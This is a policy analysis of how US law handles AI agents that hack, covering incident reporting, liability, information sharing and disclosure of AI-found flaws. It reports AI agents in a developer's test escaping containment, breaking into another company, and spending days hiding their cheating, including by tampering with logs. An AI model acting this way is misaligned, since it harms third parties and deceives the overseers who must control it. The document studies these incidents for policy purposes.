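When a customer uses a model in an attack, the developer sees the customer's instructions and account details but little of the victim's network, so it may not know whether the attack worked. It can also mistake an honest customer for a criminal. Companies hire security firms to test their networks by breaking in, and the 2025 group posed as such a firm. If developers had to report every suspicious account, the government would receive many reports about legitimate testers and learn more than it should about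 private customers. A sensible rule would require a report only when a developer has good evidence that a customer has broken into someone's network or seriously tried to attack critical infrastructure. The reports should go to CISA and the FBI, which can warn victims and pursue attackers. Some AI companies already publish or share such findings voluntarily, so the rule would mainly affect those that do not. It could not cover attackers who run a model on their own machines.

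When a developer's own agents attack, the developer has the full logs and knows that nobody gave permission. There should be far fewer such cases, so the reporting threshold can be much lower, covering any unauthorised access to someone else's computer. The developer should tell the victim first, because the victim may need to change stolen passwords before anyone else uses them. It would be reasonable to require notice to the victim within 24 hours of identifying it, and a report to CISA within 72 hours. Any rule should allow corrections without penalty, because first accounts will contain mistakes. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face added findings on 27 July and corrected its statements about third parties on 30 July.

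The main expense would be looking for incidents. Anthropic found its three cases only by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. If the reporting deadline runs from discovery, a developer can avoid reporting by never checking its logs, which puts developers that do check at a disadvantage. Congress could close this gap by requiring developers to review the logs of any test they run with safeguards off. It would also have to decide who reports when a contractor runs the test, as the security start-up Irregular did when Meta's and Google's models escaped.

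### What the state laws would have caught

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Only California's law was in force in July 2026. Brookings describes where developers must send reports under that law and how quickly, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* gives New York's shorter deadline.

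| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Trigger | "Critical safety incident" | Definition close to California's |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
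| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It resembles the other two laws but adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. No other state requires these audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor might have noticed that OpenAI's staff had seen three warnings in six weeks, while an incident report would include that fact only if the company chose to disclose it.

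California's definition of a critical safety incident has four parts, and the first three require serious harm. One covers tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the trained parameters that make it work) that causes death or injury. Another covers a developer's loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The other applies when a "catastrophic risk" comes true, meaning that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face breach meets none of these three conditions.

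The fourth part might have covered the incident. It requires a developer to report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to produce it. Painter testified that the agents spent days trying to hide their cheating, including by interfering with logs. OpenAI could argue that this happened during a test, but the test was supposed to measure hacking, not deception, and OpenAI itself called the result unprecedented. The better reading is that the company had to report the incident, though the words "materially" and "catastrophic" leave room for dispute. California is still working out how to apply its law, and in *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects the state's choices to influence AI rules elsewhere.

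If the reporting period began on 20 July, the report was due on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident. New York's deadline would have been 23 July. Neither state requires the developer to tell the victim.

The gap is clearer in Google's case, where its model guessed a password at one company and found credentials in a public repository for the other two. Nobody died, and the published account describes no deception of Google, so the hacks seem to fall outside all four parts of California's definition. The 2025 espionage campaign does too, since its known damage was far below $1 billion. Legislators wrote the definitions with catastrophes in mind, so the state laws do little about customers' attacks and cover the developer's own attacks only when something more alarming accompanies them.

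Incident reports are also less useful if nobody keeps the evidence behind them. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state laws require incident reports but don't say what investigation must follow or which records the developer must keep. An AI developer should have to keep its logs for at least as long as CIRCIA will require victims to keep theirs, because the developer may hold the only complete record of what its agents did.

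### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several federal reporting requirements. The proposals differ most on which incidents developers must report, which agency receives the reports, and whether states may set stricter requirements.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Three of the four triggers for a report would require no actual harm. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The federal rules would take precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure, the Foundation for American Innovation notes. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, put forward the bill in July after heavy criticism of a broader discussion draft he had produced in June with Lori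 Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. That draft would have restricted state rules for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

Companies would report to the Department of Homeland Security instead under the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, unveiled the week of OpenAI's announcement. They would also have to preserve forensic records, including model weights, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. Fines could reach $20 million a day. An earlier House bill, which PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) covered in June, concerns what models can do, so a developer could comply with it without disclosing that a model had hacked anyone.

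In November Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents, with civil penalties for violations, and would give the government emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning that states could adopt stronger rules (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). On 19 November the sponsors were still seeking advice on the bill's text.

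Developers fairly object that, under a floor, one break-in could require them to report to the federal government and three states on different deadlines, a burden that victims already complain about. But only California had an AI incident-reporting law in force when the agents escaped, and if federal law took precedence, a weak definition of an incident would prevent other states from filling the gap. Congress could avoid most of the conflict by letting a federal report satisfy the state duties while leaving states free to cover more incidents.

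The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the choice of agency. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that "critical safety incident" could be as hard to define as CIRCIA's reportable incident. Anthropic's proposal for a federal law would apply only once harm reaches 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. None of the break-ins that developers disclosed between July and September comes close to either threshold. "Unauthorised access to someone else's computer" is easier to apply because courts and security staff have used the concept for decades.

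CISA is a better recipient than Commerce for developers' reports of hacking incidents, provided it passes copies to CAISI. Commerce is a reasonable candidate because it includes CAISI, which tests models. But CISA can warn other possible victims and will already be receiving victims' reports under CIRCIA. If the developer in the Hugging Face case had reported to one department and the victim to another, perhaps nobody would have connected the two reports.

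### Why hacking law fits agents badly

The government can learn what happened from incident reports, but reporting doesn't make anyone pay for the damage. In his September letter, Hawley asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?"

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the obvious law to apply, but it requires proof of intent. The government must prove that a defendant knowingly or intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that accounts of the breach would read like an indictment that included a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But no person at OpenAI asked the agents to break into anything, and the agent has no criminal intent that a court would recognise. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit*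 (2026) similarly summarises an appeals court ruling as saying that an AI agent can't violate hacking law, but the person using it might. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, who once led the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said he would not look to the act as it stands.

Some lawyers think the intent requirement is easier to meet than it looks. Elimu Kajunju, an attorney at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company whose agents broke out could claim ignorance, because every developer has since known what its models can do. That strongly suggests later break-ins were foreseeable, but it does little to show that anyone intended them, because a developer can know that its agents might escape without knowing that they are entering a particular company's server. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions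 of legal accountability*, reports that some legal experts expect any criminal case to face an extremely high burden.

The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) also suggests using a provision of the act that covers recklessness. On this theory, a company that disables safeguards on a capable model and leaves it connected to outside networks might face both prosecution and lawsuits. But the provision applies only to someone who *intentionally* accesses a computer without authorisation and then *recklessly* causes damage, so prosecutors would still have to prove that the company intended the unauthorised access. Lawsuits face the same obstacle because the act allows them only when it has been violated. It also expressly excludes claims for negligent design of software.

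Ballard Spahr also sees new legal exposure in Executive Order 14409, which makes prosecuting AI-enabled attacks a priority. The order may lead to more charges against criminals who direct an agent at a victim, where intent is plain. But a president who shifts prosecutors to these cases cannot change what they have to prove, so the order does not make OpenAI's conduct in July a crime.

A developer is also unlikely to be guilty as an accomplice when a customer commits the crime. Just Security notes that accomplice liability generally requires a specific intent to further the offence, which prosecutors would struggle to prove because a general-purpose model has so many lawful uses.

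Hawley has suggested amending the act to make developers criminally liable for their agents' hacks. That would deter companies that can easily afford to pay damages, but it would also make an accident in a safety test a crime. Developers might then test less or stop reading the logs. Bailey doubts that an amendment would help, since hacking laws are supposed to be technology-neutral. If Congress wants a criminal penalty, it would do better to punish developers that hide a break-in they know about, because concealment involves intent.

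### What negligence law could do

Under negligence law, which is mostly state law, a developer can be liable without having intended harm. A victim must show that the developer owed it a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and thereby caused a loss that the law compensates. Tucker reports that Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the developer's position to that of someone who owns a tiger and leaves its cage unlocked.

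To show that OpenAI was careless, Hugging Face could cite the warnings of May and June and OpenAI's decision to resume tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal system. OpenAI would answer that it had fixed the flaw it knew about and that the agents escaped through another that nobody had discovered. A jury could reasonably side with either company. Hugging Face would have a harder time showing that the law covers its loss, because many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial harm, and the cost of investigating an intrusion and rebuilding servers may fall into that category.

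A victim may also prefer not to sue. Hugging Face has worked with OpenAI on the investigation, gained access to its restricted security models and thanked it publicly. If the companies most likely to suffer break-ins are the developers' partners and customers, courts may hear few of these cases and take years to work out what reasonable care requires.

On 29 September Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed the first suit over the breach, suing OpenAI in a California court under the state's computer-access law. It seeks no damages, only an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". When Liu reported on the case on 1 October, it had not gone beyond the complaint and that response. The suit faces at least two obstacles. California's law, like the federal one, concerns people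 who act "knowingly", and it gives the right to sue to the owner or lessee of the computer concerned. The agents did not hack LASST, so it may first have to show that it has the right to sue.

Hawley prefers a simpler principle, which he described at the September hearing as "if you break it, you pay for it". This is close to strict liability, under which a developer pays for damage however careful it was. Ohm said at the same hearing that existing negligence, product-liability and consumer-protection laws might apply, but he expects confusing case law and wants Congress to act. He urged senators to consider strict liability where agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure, a limit that would leave out Hugging Face.

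The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced in 2025 with Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, would instead classify AI systems as products, so that people could bring product-liability claims over them, according to the Office of Sen. Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. Developers would be liable for failing to take reasonable care. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objects that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. A product-liability law also may not cover some agent attacks, such as the July breach, because the model most responsible for it was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release or sell.

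There is a good case for strict liability when a developer runs a hacking test with the safeguards off. The developer chooses to run the test and controls the containment, while the victim can do almost nothing about either and would struggle to prove carelessness from outside. Careful companies would pay less than careless ones because they would have fewer break-ins, although opponents argue that both would pay the same. Opponents also argue that the rule would penalise tests meant to find dangerous abilities before release, but the bill for an incident the size of July's would be minor beside the cost of training a frontier model. Liability, whether strict or based on carelessness, depends on the victim learning who was responsible, so Congress should settle the reporting duty first.

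### The hearing of 2 December

On 2 December, the House Oversight Committee held a hearing on whether to create new rules or rely on existing ones. Members split mostly along party lines (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*), although Republicans have also sponsored several of the bills that would create new duties.

Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favours AI regulation, said developers should be required to test their most powerful models for dangerous cyber abilities before release, report serious incidents to the relevant federal regulators, and give independent evaluators enough access to check the safeguards. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said companies cannot call their models too strong to control if they leave gaps in their own systems.

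Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that is wary of new regulation, urged Congress to "put our existing laws to work". He said that people designed the test environments, issued the credentials and supervised the runs, and that the law can require them to take reasonable care and hold them responsible when they don't. He wanted more congressional oversight and more aggressive action by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can pursue companies for unfair or deceptive practices. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, said he would first want to know where existing laws fall short, such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the laws against fraud and theft. He also asked how effective a rule could be if it took two or three years to write and the technology had changed by then.

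Chilson's account of the July breach fits the record better than talk of rogue machines does. People at OpenAI saw the warnings and made the decisions, and courts can judge those decisions under negligence law. His argument about the FTC is weaker. The agency can usually fine a company only for breaking a specific rule or an earlier order, and its powers are better suited to protecting consumers than to protecting another AI company's servers.

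None of the laws that Burlison and Chilson named would have required Google to tell anyone about its three hacks, and a victim that doesn't know who attacked it can't use any of them. CIRCIA's delays lend weight to Burlison's worry about slow rules, but California moved faster. The governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and the duty to report took effect the following January. The state wrote its definitions and deadlines into the statute, while Congress left the most contested parts of CIRCIA to an agency. A federal law on agent attacks could follow California's method with a lower threshold, since it would bind only a handful of developers.

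Mandatory testing raises bigger questions about who would run the tests and whether testing could delay a release. It could help before anyone is hurt, when existing law does little. But the July breach happened during a test, so Congress would also need to set standards for containing models during testing.

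## Protecting companies that share threat information voluntarily

Most of what companies tell the government and each other about cyberattacks is voluntary. Their lawyers may advise against sharing it because a warning could expose personal data, look like collusion with a competitor or reach the press. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes much of that risk. It has lapsed twice since September 2025 and will expire again on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it.

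### What a company may share

The law lets companies monitor their own networks, or hire someone else to do it, and share what they find with each other and with the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). It does not require anyone to share. It covers defensive measures and "cyber threat indicators", which are technical signs of an attack such as the address of a malicious server or a description of an intruder's technique.

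Suppose an employee of an electricity company clicks a link in an email, which installs a program that sends data to an unfamiliar server. The security staff record the sender's address, the link, the server's address and the program's digital fingerprint. They delete the employee's name because it is unrelated to the threat. They send the rest to CISA and to other electricity companies, and another company's firewall could block the server within minutes. CISA (2024) gives companies guidance on how to share information so that the legal protections apply.

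| Risk to the company | Protection | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody sues it for sharing the information | Courts must dismiss the claim | Sharing with the government generally has to go through a Homeland Security channel |
| Sharing with competitors breaks antitrust law | Exemption for exchanging threat information | Does not cover price-fixing or dividing up markets |
| A journalist or rival requests the information | Exemption from federal and state public-records laws | Covers what the company shared, not all its records |
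| A regulator uses the information against it | Ban on such use | The regulator can still act on what it learns elsewhere |

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, notes that companies have stronger protection against lawsuits when they send information through the designated Homeland Security channels (CNAS (2026)). If the electricity company emails only an FBI agent it knows, its message is still exempt from public-records requests, but the company may lose that protection. No channel protects the company from customers who sue over the intrusion itself.

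### Two lapses and another deadline

Congress wrote the law to last ten years. Since that term ended, the law has depended on spending bills.

| Period | Status |
|---|---|
| To 30 September 2025 | In force for its original term |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed |
| To 30 January 2026 | In force under a stopgap funding law |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| To 30 September 2026 | In force under a full-year spending law |
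| To 11 December 2026 | In force under a second stopgap |

On 5 December the law was therefore in force, with six days left. Henderson (2026), in *Government Shutdown Talks Stall Over Iran War Funding Limits*, reported that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, wanted negotiators to release a funding bill that weekend. Another stopgap is the most likely outcome. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported that Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, expects one that lasts until February or March. The funding bill will renew the law only if it includes an extension, as September's did.

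A longer renewal has support from both parties, the administration's senior cyber officials and industry. In July the House passed a defence bill that would extend the law through 2035, but the Senate's version has no such provision. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) attributes the standoff to Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. Paul wants any long renewal to stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. His complaint is about the past conduct of the agency CISA, which shares its initials with the law. Gary Peters of Michigan, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused him of conflating the two, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The law has nothing to do with moderating social media,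 so Congress could debate Paul's proposal separately.

The stalemate may end in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers (Geller, 2026, *What to expect from Democrats' cybersecurity agenda in Congress*). Paul will then lose the committee chair. Peters is retiring, but Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, the next most senior Democrat on the committee, co-sponsored his bill for a ten-year extension without changes.

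It is hard to show that the lapses did much damage. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) explains that companies could keep sharing during the lapses, but the law did not protect new activity. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change". He thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. His members are also unusually likely to keep sharing, because they joined to exchange threat information, and a hospital's lawyers might react differently.

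The Congressional Research Service goes much further and warns that without the law, private exchanges and the market for outside security services "may collapse". Neither collapsed during the six weeks of the first lapse. But this is weak evidence that a permanent expiry would be harmless, because most companies probably expected Congress to renew the law and had little reason to end their arrangements.

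Daniel prefers a medium-term renewal, to give Congress time to update the law for AI. A ten-year renewal seems better, because Congress can amend the law at any time. A shorter term would help only if deadlines made legislators act, and since September 2025 a series of deadlines has produced only more extensions.

### Where the information goes

CISA runs Automated Indicator Sharing, a system for exchanging threat indicators between machines. An organisation signs an agreement, sets up a server and connects it to its security equipment, which can then receive indicators and act on them automatically. Companies can send indicators too, but the Congressional Research Service notes that most come from government agencies.

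The system's record is poor. In September 2024, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the number of indicators shared through it had fallen 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency had stopped contributing. Losing one agency could cause such a large drop only because companies were sharing little. Legal protection was in force throughout, so it was not enough to get companies to use the system.

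Much private sharing goes through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). CISA's *Information Sharing and Awareness* describes them as nonprofit organisations that the owners and operators of critical infrastructure formed for their own sectors. A bank's analyst can ask other banks whether they have seen a strange login, and the centre can pass the answer to the government. Membership is uneven. The centre for state and local governments lost its federal funding at the end of September 2025 and began charging for membership, which is hardest on places with the fewest security staff.

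The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an additional centre to share information about AI security threats across all critical infrastructure sectors. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, working with CAISI and the National Cyber Director. The plan set no opening date or budget.

Existing information-sharing centres are organised by the victim's industry, but an attacker with an AI agent can target hospitals, banks and water utilities at once. An AI company that notices such an attack has no obvious single centre to call. An AI centre would give it one, but would also be one more body for companies to deal with, alongside CISA, the FBI and Gold Eagle, which handles unpatched flaws. It would be worth adding if AI developers joined and it sent their warnings on through the existing centres, since a centre made up only of AI companies would leave out the people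 who need the warnings.

CISA is also rebuilding the arrangements for officials and companies to meet. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security closed the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which had let them discuss security in private, exempt from the open-meeting rules that normally apply to outside advisers. By September 2026 CISA was setting up a new coordination structure, ANCHOR, according to *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026).

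The 2015 law does not replace such a structure. It protects an electricity company that passes on a server's address, but it may not protect one that explains which of its substations would be hardest to replace, because that is neither an indicator nor a defensive measure. Companies' candour in ANCHOR will depend on who can obtain the minutes and whether regulators attend.

All of these channels also need staff to handle the information companies share. Daniel said that CISA had issued fewer alerts over the past year, and blamed cuts to its staff and budget. From 14 February to 30 April 2026, the information-sharing law was in force, but the department that runs its main channel had no regular funding.

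### What AI companies learn about their customers

The 2015 law does not mention AI. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), which drew on a meeting of experts, lists insufficient data sharing among the main challenges for defenders. According to Bureaucracy Times, the experts also thought that uncertainty about liability made companies reluctant to share information about AI tools. GAO did not measure how much sharing this uncertainty prevents.

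Much of what an AI company learns about misuse already fits the law's definitions. If a customer uses a model to attack a water utility, the server addresses, the exploit code and the method of attack are all indicators. The company may share them even if another law would otherwise forbid it. Daniel agrees that one could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires.

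The law fits other information less well. It protects companies that share information about efforts to harm a computer system or the data on it, but excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms. Daniel wants Congress to add distillation attacks, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train a copy. The copier may have only broken the terms of service. The law also may not cover tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. It covers methods of defeating a "security control", but a safeguard that stops a model from writing malware protects other people's computers, and a court might not see it as a control on the developer's own system. Congress could settle both questions by adding a sentence or two to the law's definitions.

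Several AI companies publish threat reports, which typically describe an attacker, explain how the attacker used the company's model and announce that the company has closed the accounts. Anthropic's November 2025 report on the espionage campaign is the best known. The same month, Google's threat intelligence team described a different kind of misuse, in which an experimental program called PROMPTFLUX prompted Google's Gemini model to rewrite the program's code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. Google had not seen PROMPTFLUX break into a victim's network.

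PROMPTFLUX also shows why AI may make the simplest indicators less useful. If malware changes its code for every victim, a fingerprint from the first attack will not identify the second. A description of technique, such as a program on an office computer sending requests to a language model, stays useful longer. But someone has to write that description, and the recipient has to understand it.

Public reports are a poor way to warn potential victims because they often come out weeks or months after the attacks. Anthropic says it shared the technical indicators from the espionage campaign privately. That can be the right choice, because attackers can use published indicators to work out what to change, but outsiders then can't check how many defenders received the indicators or how soon.

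No single company sees all threat activity. GAO describes a February 2026 attack in which an unskilled intruder used several commercial AI services to exploit stolen passwords. Each provider could have seen only its own part of the attack. Sharing information between AI companies would help most in a case like this, and the law's antitrust exemption reduces the legal risk for competitors that do so.

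Such exchanges make the main objection to the law more serious. In 2015, critics feared that companies would give the government their customers' personal information and that officials would use it for purposes other than security. Supporters point to the duty to remove personal information and the limits on how agencies can use the rest. The Congressional Research Service reports that recent inspector general reviews have found no personal information shared in violation of the law.

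That answer is fair for server addresses and file fingerprints, but less so for chatbot conversations, which may include details about a customer's health, work and family. The law requires a company to remove only information that it knows is personal and that is not directly related to the threat. A reasonable precaution would be for companies to share the technical details first and withhold the customer's identity and full conversations until investigators obtain a court order, except in emergencies. This would also protect legitimate security testers.

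### Should sharing stay voluntary?

Voluntary sharing is faster than any reporting requirement now expected. The electricity company in the example could warn others at 9:00 on Monday, while its CIRCIA report would not be due until Thursday. It can also share failed attacks and unconfirmed suspicions, which CIRCIA would not require it to report. GAO notes that an investigation found in June 2026 that an attacker had used AI agents to test malware against different security products. At that stage there was no victim to file a report, so only those who noticed the testing could have warned anyone.

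Engineers also speak more freely when they aren't writing for a regulator. If any guess could later count as a false statement, lawyers would review each message and engineers would stop sharing their guesses.

A company that shares information voluntarily can leave out whatever embarrasses it, as Google at first did with its model's break-ins. Even honest companies have too little incentive to share, because the company that shares bears the burden while others get most of the benefit.

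The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require some companies that see attacks on thousands of customers, such as security firms and cloud providers, to share threat information. A mandate on a few dozen such firms would bring in far more information than one on thousands of small utilities. But many of these security firms and cloud providers sell this information, and they might collect less of it if they had to give it away. If compliance depended on the number of indicators shared, they could also send millions of worthless ones.

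It makes more sense to require reports of confirmed break-ins, from both victims and AI developers, and to leave early warnings voluntary. An incident report goes to the government once or a few times, while threat indicators can pass continuously among companies and government agencies. Congress should renew the 2015 law to support the sharing of indicators, even if CIRCIA works perfectly. It could also require CISA to publish how many indicators come from companies, how quickly it passes them on and how often recipients use them to block an attack.

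## Disclosing and fixing the flaws that AI finds

Threat indicators help defenders against attacks that have already begun. AI also finds thousands of flaws that nobody is known to have exploited, and for each one somebody has to tell the software's maker, write a patch and get users to install it. Coordinated disclosure, the custom for handling such flaws, dates from a time when finding a serious one usually took a skilled person a lot of work. No federal statute sets its deadlines.

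### From discovery to installation

Suppose a researcher is studying a free program that reads image files. Two volunteers maintain it, and thousands of commercial products include it. She notices that a malformed image makes the program write outside the memory it has set aside. To validate the finding, she reproduces the error, works out whether an attacker could trigger it, judges how much harm it could do and checks whether anyone has already reported it.

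She then writes privately to the maintainers. If they don't answer, she can ask a coordinator such as CISA to try to reach them. The embargo starts when she sends the report. The maintainers write a patch and test that it doesn't break anything else. They may also warn companies that ship the program so those companies can prepare their own updates, but each additional person who knows makes a leak more likely.

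On publication day the maintainers release the patch and an advisory. The researcher often holds back the full technical details for a few more weeks, because attackers can compare the old code with the new and work out where the flaw was. Every product that includes the program then needs its own update, which users have to install.

Without a deadline, a maker can ignore a report indefinitely, because customers who don't know about the flaw can't complain. But if finders published at once, attackers would learn of the flaw before anyone had a patch. Ninety days is a compromise between those two dangers and isn't based on data about how long repairs take. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws, helped make the 90-day deadline standard in the 2010s.

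### What Project Glasswing found, and what makers fixed

Project Glasswing has produced the most detailed public record of AI-found flaws moving through these steps. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft among the launch partners. Anthropic gave more than 40 other organisations access to Mythos Preview. In June it added about 150 more in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

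Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners scanned their own software and found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within about a month. Outsiders cannot see most of those findings or check whether the partners fixed the flaws. Anthropic also scanned open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and publishes a dashboard of the results (2026).

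| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Answered by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the possible flaws at the launch in April, and only 1.7% by November. The share of *reported* flaws with a patch is more informative, since maintainers can't fix flaws they don't know about. It doubled from 6% in May to 12% in November. Over the same period, the share of reports that maintainers had answered fell from 91% to 71%. Some of the unanswered reports were new, but the drop is also consistent with maintainers falling behind.

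Validation is also slow. Outside firms had reviewed only a sixth of the possible flaws by November, and Anthropic says human review is the bottleneck in disclosure. It has many confirmed flaws that it has not yet reported for lack of capacity. It sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without independent review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them.

The reviewers confirmed 94% of the findings they checked, including flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. The model also tends to overrate severity. Of the first 1,752 findings that it rated high or critical and that people then assessed, 91% were real but only 62% were actually that severe.

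VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes and calls the result "a staggering failure". Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared both sets of figures and found that VulnCheck had counted only entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while the 629 figure includes every patch that maintainers released after a report, whether or not they replied. VulnCheck also describes 7,349 findings as public, but many of those entries contain little more than a date and a code that will let outsiders verify the details later. The 629 figure is the better one to use, though it still leaves seven out of eight reported flaws without a known patch.

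Software makers can fix flaws much faster in code they own. In May, Anthropic said that businesses had used one of its publicly available models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, more than twenty times the number of open-source patches that Glasswing had produced by then. It explained that the businesses were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

### The maintainers' side

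Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free tool for transferring data that a vast number of devices and programs use. In 2025 he complained that people were sending him AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist. Early in 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for reports and left HackerOne, a platform for submitting them. It soon returned but did not restore the rewards. By April junk reports were no longer a problem, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. The project was receiving more reports than before, and a larger share described real flaws than in 2024.

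Valid reports also burdened maintainers, who can delete an obviously false report in a minute but may need days to fix a real flaw. Stenberg predicted that the "avalanche" would worsen the overload. In May he spent hours on five findings from Mythos Preview that he had received as confirmed, and ended up with one low-severity flaw. VulnCheck reports that curl later rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service, rated six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess the other nine. Cornelißen writes that since 26 October curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public and has reserved private handling for serious ones.

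In May, Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, called its security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because people kept finding the same flaws with the same tools. He asked people who find flaws to read the documentation and write a patch. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, now requires anyone reporting a flaw in its own systems to include a working demonstration of the harm.

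In late 2025, Google and FFmpeg's developers argued publicly over who should fix the flaws that AI finds. FFmpeg is a free video-processing program, maintained largely by volunteers and built into browsers, media players and streaming services. Google's AI agent had found a flaw in FFmpeg's support for a file format from 1990s video games. The developers fixed it but complained that one of the world's richest companies was using AI to find problems in volunteers' code and leaving the volunteers to fix them by a deadline. They wanted Google to send patches or money.

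Google's defenders answered that the flaw existed whether or not Google reported it. They were right about the risk. An attacker can choose an obscure format because nobody maintains it, as long as the victim's software will open the file. Reporting the flaw was also better for users than keeping quiet. But FFmpeg was complaining about the burden of repairing it, and a company that earns money from the software and can search it at scale is better able than volunteers to pay for the repair.

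### Does secrecy still help?

An embargo protects users only while attackers don't know about the flaw. In April 2026, Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for the widely used cloud software OpenStack, asked other maintainers whether embargoes still made sense. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, posted to oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source flaws, he wrote that he was tempted to assume others could easily find anything a language model had found, and to stop handling such reports in secret.

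Stanley was partly concerned about workload. OpenStack already limited embargoes to 90 days, but he said its processes were "bursting at the seams". Only a few trusted people may see a flaw while a project handles it in private. If the project handles it in public, any contributor can help to fix it, and people who find it later can see that someone has already reported it. Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, pointed to maintainers of the Linux kernel and of three major programs for looking up internet addresses who seemed to agree.

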